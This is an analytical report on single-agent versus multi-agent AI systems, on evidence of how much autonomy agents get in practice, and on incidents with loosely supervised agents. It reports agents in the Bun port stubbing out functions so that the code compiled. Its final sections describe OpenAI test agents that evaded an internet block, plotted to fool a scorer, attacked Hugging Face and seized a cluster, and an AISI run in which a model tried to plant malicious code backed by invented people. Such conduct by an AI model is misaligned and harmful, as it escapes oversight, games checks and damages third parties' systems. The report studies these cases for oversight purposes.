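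In a study by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, accuracy improved because there were five agents' answers to choose from, and having the agents debate removed some of that gain. On average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, and the agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating.

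Across nine studies, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single models given repeated samples or a matched budget. Teams scored lower on average in eight of the nine studies.

Debate can do harm because agents sometimes talk one another out of correct answers. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round of debate, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If these chances are constant, debate lowers average accuracy whenever it starts above:

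a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose, with invented values, that a round of debate corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and makes 10% of correct answers wrong (b). Debate then raises accuracy only if it starts below a threshold of 75%. It would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, but lower it from 90% to 84%. This could be one reason why teams help strong agents less, although better models may also be less likely to abandon a correct answer.

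*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, the two tied.

### Why one agent should win in theory

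Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument for using one agent. Suppose that one agent sees all the relevant material, while a team answers from messages written on the basis of the same material. The single agent could write those messages to itself and then answer as the team would. It can therefore do at least as well. In the notation of information theory, where Y is the correct answer, C the full context, M the messages and I the information that one thing provides about another:

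I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees, and that it has all the information any team member has. A team could do better if either assumption fails.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in succession, such as who governed the town where a particular film's director was born. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, giving each system the same maximum number of thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.8% for the best kind of team. With 10,000 tokens, they were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were ahead at 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning.

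An analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers suggests that a single agent and a team of agents working in sequence have somewhat different strengths. The single agent alone answered 124 questions correctly, and the team alone answered 72. Both succeeded on 265 questions and both failed on 714. The team considered more possible answers, which sometimes led it to the right one and sometimes away from it. Choosing perfectly between the two for each question would have produced 39% correct answers, compared with 33% for the single agent. This is a small example of the routing gain in the patchwork argument, though nobody has shown how to choose perfectly.

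Tran and Kiela also tested the assumption of perfect context use by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the sequential team did. Dividing the work may have helped the model recover the useful parts. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. An insurer might therefore benefit from a team on badly scanned documents, but should not expect to just because a file contains unnecessary pages. The experiments used only text and no tools.

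A team may also do better than one agent when its members have different information. A repair company's agent may know when its builders are free, while the insurer's agent knows what the policy covers. By talking, they can learn facts that neither could work out by thinking longer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent starts with the same information and has no outside source, messages cannot add any information about the answer, though they can still help a model use what it already has. But having different information does not guarantee a benefit. When he divided clues between agents running an open-weight model, they scored lower after debating than random guessing among four choices would. The agents largely failed to share the clues and understand them together.

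*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is more favourable to teams. It found that a "mixture of agents", in which several agents answer and another combines their answers, gave the best results for a given amount of computation. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, neither this method nor debate did better than voting on a broad test of knowledge when each used the same number of tokens. Different tasks, models and measures of computation may explain the disagreement. The more favourable study also found that a larger model can give better results with less computation than a smaller model given more. An insurer should therefore try a stronger single agent before building a team.

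### Long tasks

A single agent on a long task fills its context with earlier work, and models often become less accurate as their context grows. Dividing the task gives each agent a fresh context, but information may be lost in the handover. Anchan and Sen call the first problem the attention tax and the second the handoff tax. A team does better when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

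Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With figures chosen for illustration, its chance of a mistake rises from about 1% at the first transaction to 5% at the twenty-second and 19% at the hundredth. Each handover fails about 2% of the time. The following calculation uses those figures to compare one agent with a chain of agents that each check five transactions:

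| Transactions | One agent checks all of them correctly | The chain of agents does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 16% |

The handovers barely pay for themselves at ten transactions, but by fifty they make a large difference.

Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes for a real model on a ledger task. They used tests of single agents and individual handovers to predict that the chain would start to outperform a single agent at ten transactions. In tests at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the chain did better each time, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one model and one task, and the shortest test was twice the predicted crossover length.

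Anchan and Sen describe a more extreme case from a study by Meyerson and colleagues, in which a system solved, without a single error, a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that requires a million steps. Each agent saw only what it needed for one step, and the system chose each move by a vote among several attempts. Without corrections, a system would need to fail at fewer than one step in 1.4 million to have even a 50% chance of completing a million steps. Voting can achieve an error rate that low when mistakes on a small, well-defined step are mostly unrelated.

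The benefit on long tasks may not require several agents. One agent can summarise its finished work, clear its context and continue from the summary. This gives it a fresh start, with overhead similar to that of handing the work to another agent. Developers who see a team do better on a long task should check whether one agent with better memory management would do just as well.

### Replacing a team with one agent

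Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned three teams of agents into single agents. Each member's role became a "skill", a description of a type of work with instructions for doing it. For example, one team had separate agents to break a maths problem into steps, solve it and verify the solution. A single agent replaced them and did all three in one model call.

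| Task | Team's score | Single agent's score | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions needing several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The single agents also took about half as long on average. The programming result is weak evidence about code quality, because the test checked only for valid syntax. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model by 2026, but a newer model could probably combine the roles at least as easily.

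According to Li, this replacement works only if the agents can work in sequence without losing anything, share the same history and use the same model. One agent cannot faithfully replace agents that hold private information, draw independent samples, oppose one another or use models with different abilities. A team of identical copies that pass a claim down a line is therefore easier to replace than the insurer's agent and a builder's agent in a negotiation, where each side has information and interests that it may not want to reveal.

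An agent with many skills can struggle to choose the right one. Li gave agents libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that they chose reliably until the library reached a certain size, beyond which their accuracy fell sharply. Similar skills caused much of the confusion. It helped to sort the skills into categories, so that the agent chose a category first and then a skill within it. A single agent with a very large library therefore also needs something like an orchestrator, even if it exchanges no messages with other agents.

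### Teams of small models

The cost argument for patchwork AGI predicts that groups of cheap agents could replace an expensive one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In the team, an orchestrator assigned work to three small agents that searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agents used the same kinds of tools directly. In these results, the orchestrator and both single agents reasoned before acting:

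| Test | Team of 8-billion models | One 8-billion model | One 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, tasks that require tools | 23.0% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 55.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA, PhD-level science | 58.6% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, questions needing several facts | 14.0% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE, very hard expert questions | 4.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

The team did better than a single model of the same size on every test, and roughly matched a model four times as large on three of them. It led by ten points in mathematics, though the scores are consistent with a test of 60 problems, which would make the lead six problems. With reasoning turned off, the team was also much faster, taking 7.9 seconds per question compared with 32.9 for the larger model.

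Part of the advantage may have come from memory. The team kept a short structured record of its progress, while the single agents reread their whole history at every turn. The experiment changed both the number of agents and the form of memory, so it can't show how much a single agent would have improved with the same record.

Reasoning made the most difference in the orchestrator. Turning it on there alone raised the team's mathematics score from 20% to 55%. This resembles the sudden gain a better orchestrator might bring to a patchwork. But reasoning also raised the single small model's score from 20% to 40%, so better coordination can explain only part of the increase.

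Kim and colleagues found the reverse when they mixed stronger and weaker models. The quality of the agents under the orchestrator mattered more than the quality of the orchestrator. The results may differ because the agents in the small-model team mostly did narrow searches and calculations, which left most of the thinking to the orchestrator. If each agent has to make difficult judgements, a good plan cannot make up for misjudging the photographs.

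Mixing models did not reliably help in Kim and colleagues' experiments either. On web research, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of strong models alone, while mixed teams that debated gained 2.0 points. But these were general models that differed in overall ability. A patchwork AGI would depend on combining models that are each best at something different, and such combinations remain largely untested.

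### The size of a team

A task that benefits from a second agent may not benefit from a twentieth. If every agent can talk to every other, 8 agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. An orchestrator that handles all the messages needs only one link to each agent, but it can become a bottleneck, and its mistakes affect every agent.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave software development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents. Token use per agent was usually lowest in teams of about eight, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 40,000 each, use per agent is 60% lower but the total is more than three times as high. Token use per agent also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

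The best team size depends on the model and how the team works. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Despite these limits, an insurer can run a thousand copies of one agent on a thousand separate claims. The copies need little coordination because each works on its own claim. They may still miss the same problems, but the insurer can use many agents to process claims faster without first showing that teamwork improves how each claim is handled.

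### Which tasks favour many agents

Using several agents on a single insurance claim makes most sense when the parts are large and separate. After a hurricane, a hotel might submit thousands of pages of invoices, policies, photographs and weather records. Several agents could study different parts at once, and each would have less material to keep track of. One agent should usually handle the whole claim when it involves a burst pipe and a two-page policy. One agent should also usually handle a long exchange with a customer in which each question depends on the previous answer, unless the history becomes too long for it to use well.

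A specialist agent is worth adding if it has a tool, information or ability that the main agent lacks, and if the gain is larger than what is lost in the handover. A second copy of the main agent with a different job title rarely meets both conditions. Independent checking can also be worthwhile, but an insurer should compare it with the simpler option of running the same agent several times.

For any fixed task, better models should weaken the case for specialists. In the four-step example, a single agent would make the patchwork unnecessary before it overtook any specialist. The team with imperfect handovers settles 70% of claims correctly, and a single agent would match that once its success rates at photographs and fraud both reached 88%, compared with 95% for the specialists. If it reached 95% at both, it would settle 81% of claims correctly.

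The experiments partly support this prediction. Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini and found that both single agents and sequential teams improved, but the teams never gained a consistent advantage. In Żywot and colleagues' study, a team of only 32-billion-parameter models scored 23.6% on GAIA, against 23.0% for a single model of that size. However, most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and better models could also lose less information in handovers and be better orchestrators.

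As models improve, people will also give them longer and harder tasks, on which even the best single agent will again do some steps poorly and have too much material to keep track of. Teams could therefore remain useful for the hardest tasks AI can do, while single agents take over easier ones. An insurer might replace its team with one agent for household claims just as it starts using a team for a claim on a hurricane-damaged hotel.

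Other reasons for using many agents do not depend on models being weak. Companies will want to keep control of their own data and permissions, so however capable the insurer's agent becomes, it will still have to get the repair date for the ceiling from the builder's system. A small model may also remain cheaper for routine work.

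## How much autonomy agents are given in practice

An insurer may have good reasons to use many agents, or to stop reviewing their work, and still have done neither. The most detailed evidence on how much autonomy users actually give agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

The study uses whole sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to measure how long the agent worked and when users stepped in. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running some code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not join the calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the conversations, so they had Claude judge what each call was for and whether a person was involved.

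### Turns, approvals and interruptions

A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came almost entirely from the longest 1% of turns.

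Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

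That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. People who give up on the agent early never reach 750 sessions, so the users who remain may have trusted it more from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many serious mistakes users catch. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

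Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### What the agents were doing

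In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The researchers treat the 73% as an upper bound because, when they checked Claude's classifications by hand, some calls classified as involving a person did not, while those classified as involving no one were nearly always classified correctly. However, the classifications may miss customers who review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

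The 73% is also a percentage of calls, not of deployments, so an agent that makes 200 calls to edit a program counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single call to look up an address.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to find get the least supervision.

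Claude also rated groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. These are some of the groups that Anthropic lists:

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Fixing live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |

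An insurer should withdraw supervision in roughly this order, starting with work in which mistakes do little harm. But Anthropic chose these groups because they were extreme in risk or autonomy, so the relationship looks neater in the table than it is. Few of all the groups combined high risk with high autonomy, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. Some of the cryptocurrency trades may have been simulated too.

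Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The study therefore mostly covers work that people can test before using it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way, and that trust could develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer may take a lot of effort.

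### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas turn length should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. It also points to its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

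The smooth growth suggests that something other than new models mattered, but it doesn't show how much usable autonomy went unused. Users may have become more trusting or more ambitious, and the product was improving. Turn length also depends on who the users are and what they are working on, so the fact that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January doesn't imply that the models became less capable. Over the same period, the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

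The staff figures are better evidence, because people intervened less and got better results. However, the models may also have improved over those months, in which case the staff were using new ability rather than an existing surplus. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the same model more autonomy in randomly chosen sessions and comparing the results.

Comparing turn length with METR's time horizon is a poor way to measure the overhang, because turn length is how long the agent runs, while the horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes when Anthropic made the comparison. But suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for a task that takes a programmer five hours. A user who lets it finish has given it all the autonomy the task requires, and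 the turn still lasts only 20 minutes. If a faster model did the same work in ten minutes, turn length would halve with no change in autonomy.

The tests also differ from ordinary use because METR's agents have no user to consult and cannot do real damage. Users mostly ask for small things, so a median turn of 45 seconds may reflect short requests more than distrust. Anthropic accepts that the two measures are not directly comparable, but thinks that together they are evidence of an overhang, meaning that agents can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

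The size of the overhang also depends on how often an agent must succeed to count as "handling" a task. A programmer who reviews the result may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, and could reasonably give it much longer tasks than most users do. An insurer that lets an agent pay claims without review needs a far higher success rate. The same agent could therefore have too little autonomy in one job and too much in another.

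### Agents in production

Companies that build agents for regular use often limit how much the agents do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with 20 case studies, using data from April to November 2025. The survey found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, as noted earlier, and that 47% take fewer than five.

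These percentages are based on a fraction of the survey's 306 responses. Only 86 respondents described systems in production or in a pilot phase, and 60 answered the question about steps. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 68%, and this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through events, a course and professional networks.

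In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks. It does each task on its own but cannot change the overall plan. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it restricted the agent to an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

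The team behind the insurance agent learns about some mistakes slowly, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals, so it has another model rate its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest, which is one of the combinations that make sense in theory. Other teams limit the damage a mistake can do. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report, and an engineer makes the repair. Just over half of the surveyed systems mainly served their own company's employees, who can spot errors before customers see them.

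Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Research prototypes took many more steps than production agents, so longer runs were technically possible. Whether this difference is a deployment overhang depends on reliability, which was the developers' main difficulty. If longer runs would have produced more errors than the company could accept, the short limits wasted little usable autonomy.

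New models do not automatically remove such limits. Developers tune their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, so switching to a more capable model can break a working agent. Some teams therefore run old models alongside new ones, and practice can fall behind capability even when nobody distrusts the new model. The study predates the models of 2026, and respondents may have counted steps in different ways.

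### What companies report in surveys

Later surveys are larger but cover autonomy in less detail. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

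These figures measure how widely companies use agents, and provide little information about how closely people supervise them. An insurer with 500 agents would count as scaling agents whether they drafted settlements for handlers to approve or paid claims without approval. Use also appears uneven within each company, because the share of companies scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or human resources, was much lower than 40%.

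*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat in July and August about production changes, meaning changes to systems in live use. In July, 75% of organisations that deploy autonomous agents either let automated tests alone approve some of these changes or were building systems to allow it within a year. By August, this had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

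The 56% in August combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were working towards it. Some of the fall may therefore reflect abandoned plans rather than withdrawn permissions.

The evidence for a real change in the market is also limited. VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected groups of readers and panel members each month. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points. People with the final say over AI purchases made up a larger share of respondents in August. This should have raised the overall figure, because they were more in favour of unreviewed changes than respondents as a whole in both months. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

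The surveys did not establish why respondents became more cautious. Highly publicised failures of agents that summer may have contributed. Among companies that tested AI before deployment, 61% also said that, in the past year, at least one agent or language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

Other surveys suggest that companies are granting more autonomy. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a survey of IT and security staff, and Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers one of business managers. A survey by Tata Consultancy Services, described in Russian in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, gives a much lower figure. Their results and VentureBeat's differ widely because the questions do:

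| People surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI now takes actions that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| 3,600 managers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Their teams' AI can act without routine review or finish processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| VentureBeat's August respondents at organisations with autonomous agents | Some low-risk production changes already go ahead without human review | 32% |
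| Over 1,300 business leaders in 25 countries | Agents may make decisions across several business functions without human approval | 10% |

All four results could be true at once. An insurer that recently let an agent pay claims for broken windows could answer yes to the first two questions. It would answer no to the third if people still approved every change to its computer systems, and no to the last if agents needed approval in all its other work.

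The 54–59% figure is particularly weak evidence about agents because it covers several types of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which software follows fixed rules. Companies can leave such software unattended without trusting an agent's judgement.

Managers may not know how much autonomy their systems have, either. In the survey of IT and security staff, 84% said they could see how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. A company that cannot see an agent's actions will struggle to interrupt the agent in time, even if a person is officially supervising it.

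### The Bun port

The averages leave out the most ambitious uses. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year to translate them. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows and as many as 64 copies of Claude running at once.

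In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or corrected code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the changes they asked for. The reviewers saw only the proposed code, so that they would not simply accept the first agent's reasoning. The agents translated all 1,448 files, then worked through about 16,000 compilation errors, and then fixed failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

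Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, read over the resulting guides, and tried the process on three files. He then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Two of these problems came from how the agents worked together or interpreted their goal. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a workspace began to run commands that could hide or discard one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four workspaces. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

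No person could have read all the code in that time. The port added over a million lines, so someone working eight hours a day would have had to read about 190 lines a minute for 11 days. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could check both the Zig and Rust versions.

Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the port since a version released on 17 June, and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence supporting the claim.

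Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. His account covers one project that succeeded, so it can't show how often such projects fail. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, an extensive set of tests could check the new program automatically, and mistakes could not reach users until someone released the code.

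### The laboratories' own research

AI companies also report what share of their research is done by agents. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model's judgement of who led a project is more subjective than a measure such as how often a researcher had to correct Claude, though the increase may well be real.

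OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such help can be much higher than the agent's unaided rate. If agents completed 80% of tasks but needed help with half of those, their unaided success rate would be 40%.

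### Autonomous systems or large supervised ones

The number of agents is a poor measure of their autonomy. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) separates how far a single agent proceeds without human involvement from how many agents work together and who coordinates them. A programmer may run dozens of agents while still arranging every handover between them by hand, which Osmani calls "fleet cosplay". At the other extreme, a manager agent takes work from a queue, assigns it, checks the results and calls a person only when something goes wrong.

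Osmani also summarises a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In programming, at least, people seem to have handed over execution much more than planning.

The Bun port fits this description. The agents wrote and reviewed code without a person approving each change, so the individual edits were close to autonomous. But Sumner could stop the work at any time, and nothing reached users before he decided whether to merge it. The project as a whole was therefore supervised, with one person overseeing up to 64 agents. Judging by their figures, the laboratories' research seems to be supervised in the same way. These are mostly large supervised systems in which people approve bigger pieces of work than they used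 to.

Other agents now give some of that approval. Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in which a separate reviewer agent decides on actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Such a system is autonomous unless a person can still check or interrupt the work. How much autonomy to give an agent is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue. Claude Code, for example, helped one engineer produce a million lines of code in 11 days, but by default it still asks new users to approve each action.

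An insurer could not simply copy Sumner's arrangement. Programmers can let agents make thousands of mistakes and correct them before release, but a payment takes effect as soon as it goes out. If one manager watched 64 agents settle claims and changed their instructions whenever she saw a pattern of errors, the insurer would already have paid those claims by the time she noticed the pattern. It could get closer to the Bun port by holding each day's payments until automated checks had run and a person had examined a sample. The manager would then approve a batch instead of each claim, and could stop the whole batch if the sample revealed a serious fault.

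## Failures of loosely supervised agents and the dispute over limits

Holding each day's payments for a check protects an insurer only while its agents keep to their assigned work. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents went far outside a test they were taking and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own inquiry.

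### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent software with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

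On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

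The attack could not have improved their scores. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper describing the test, and believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs at once and passed.

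Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some agents then turned to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff began to investigate after a security alert on 19 July and connected the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

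### What tests of single agents miss

The agents divided the work among themselves. One with a large remaining budget took over the research on fooling the scorer and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Some experiments required a group because an agent had to risk failing its own task to produce information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

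METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and much of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The agents also took on one another's goals. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, over 90% soon joined it, although many recognised that it was outside their task. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no permission to damage real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if someone with authority had approved. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. These refusals suggest that the agents' training still had some effect, but hundreds of other agents continued the attack.

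A test of single agents can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board. A developer that tests 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing none do it. If the developer then runs 10,000 agents together, it should expect about ten to try, and one board may be enough to cause an incident if other agents can find it. The test measures how often an agent starts a board, but not how many others would join, which mostly determines the size of the incident. An insurer would have the same gap in its evidence if it tested its claims agents one at a time, then ran thousands with a shared document store.

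The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. METR warns that the model's summaries may have made the agents seem better coordinated, and their motives more innocent, than they were.

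### Test conditions and ordinary use

Several features of the incident were specific to the test. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, given some of them budgets large enough to run for days, and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The impossible tasks mattered a great deal, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that running agents with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

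OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

The unauthorised communication began before the test. An agent left the first known note for others during training on 12 May, and the behaviour became more common during a training run. OpenAI believes that it grew out of training agents to work in teams, a skill that customers want. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how important this was. They rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Agents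 had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own, described in AISI's *Incident Report*. It was smaller, and the conditions differed in important ways:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into test software | Solve a security challenge on a simulated network |
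| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them in contact | 122 runs with seven models |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Allowed |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Impossible tasks | Many | Faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs |
| Unsanctioned activity | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Discovery | An alert eight days after the main attack began | An alert three days after the activity began; staff stopped all runs within an hour |

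Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

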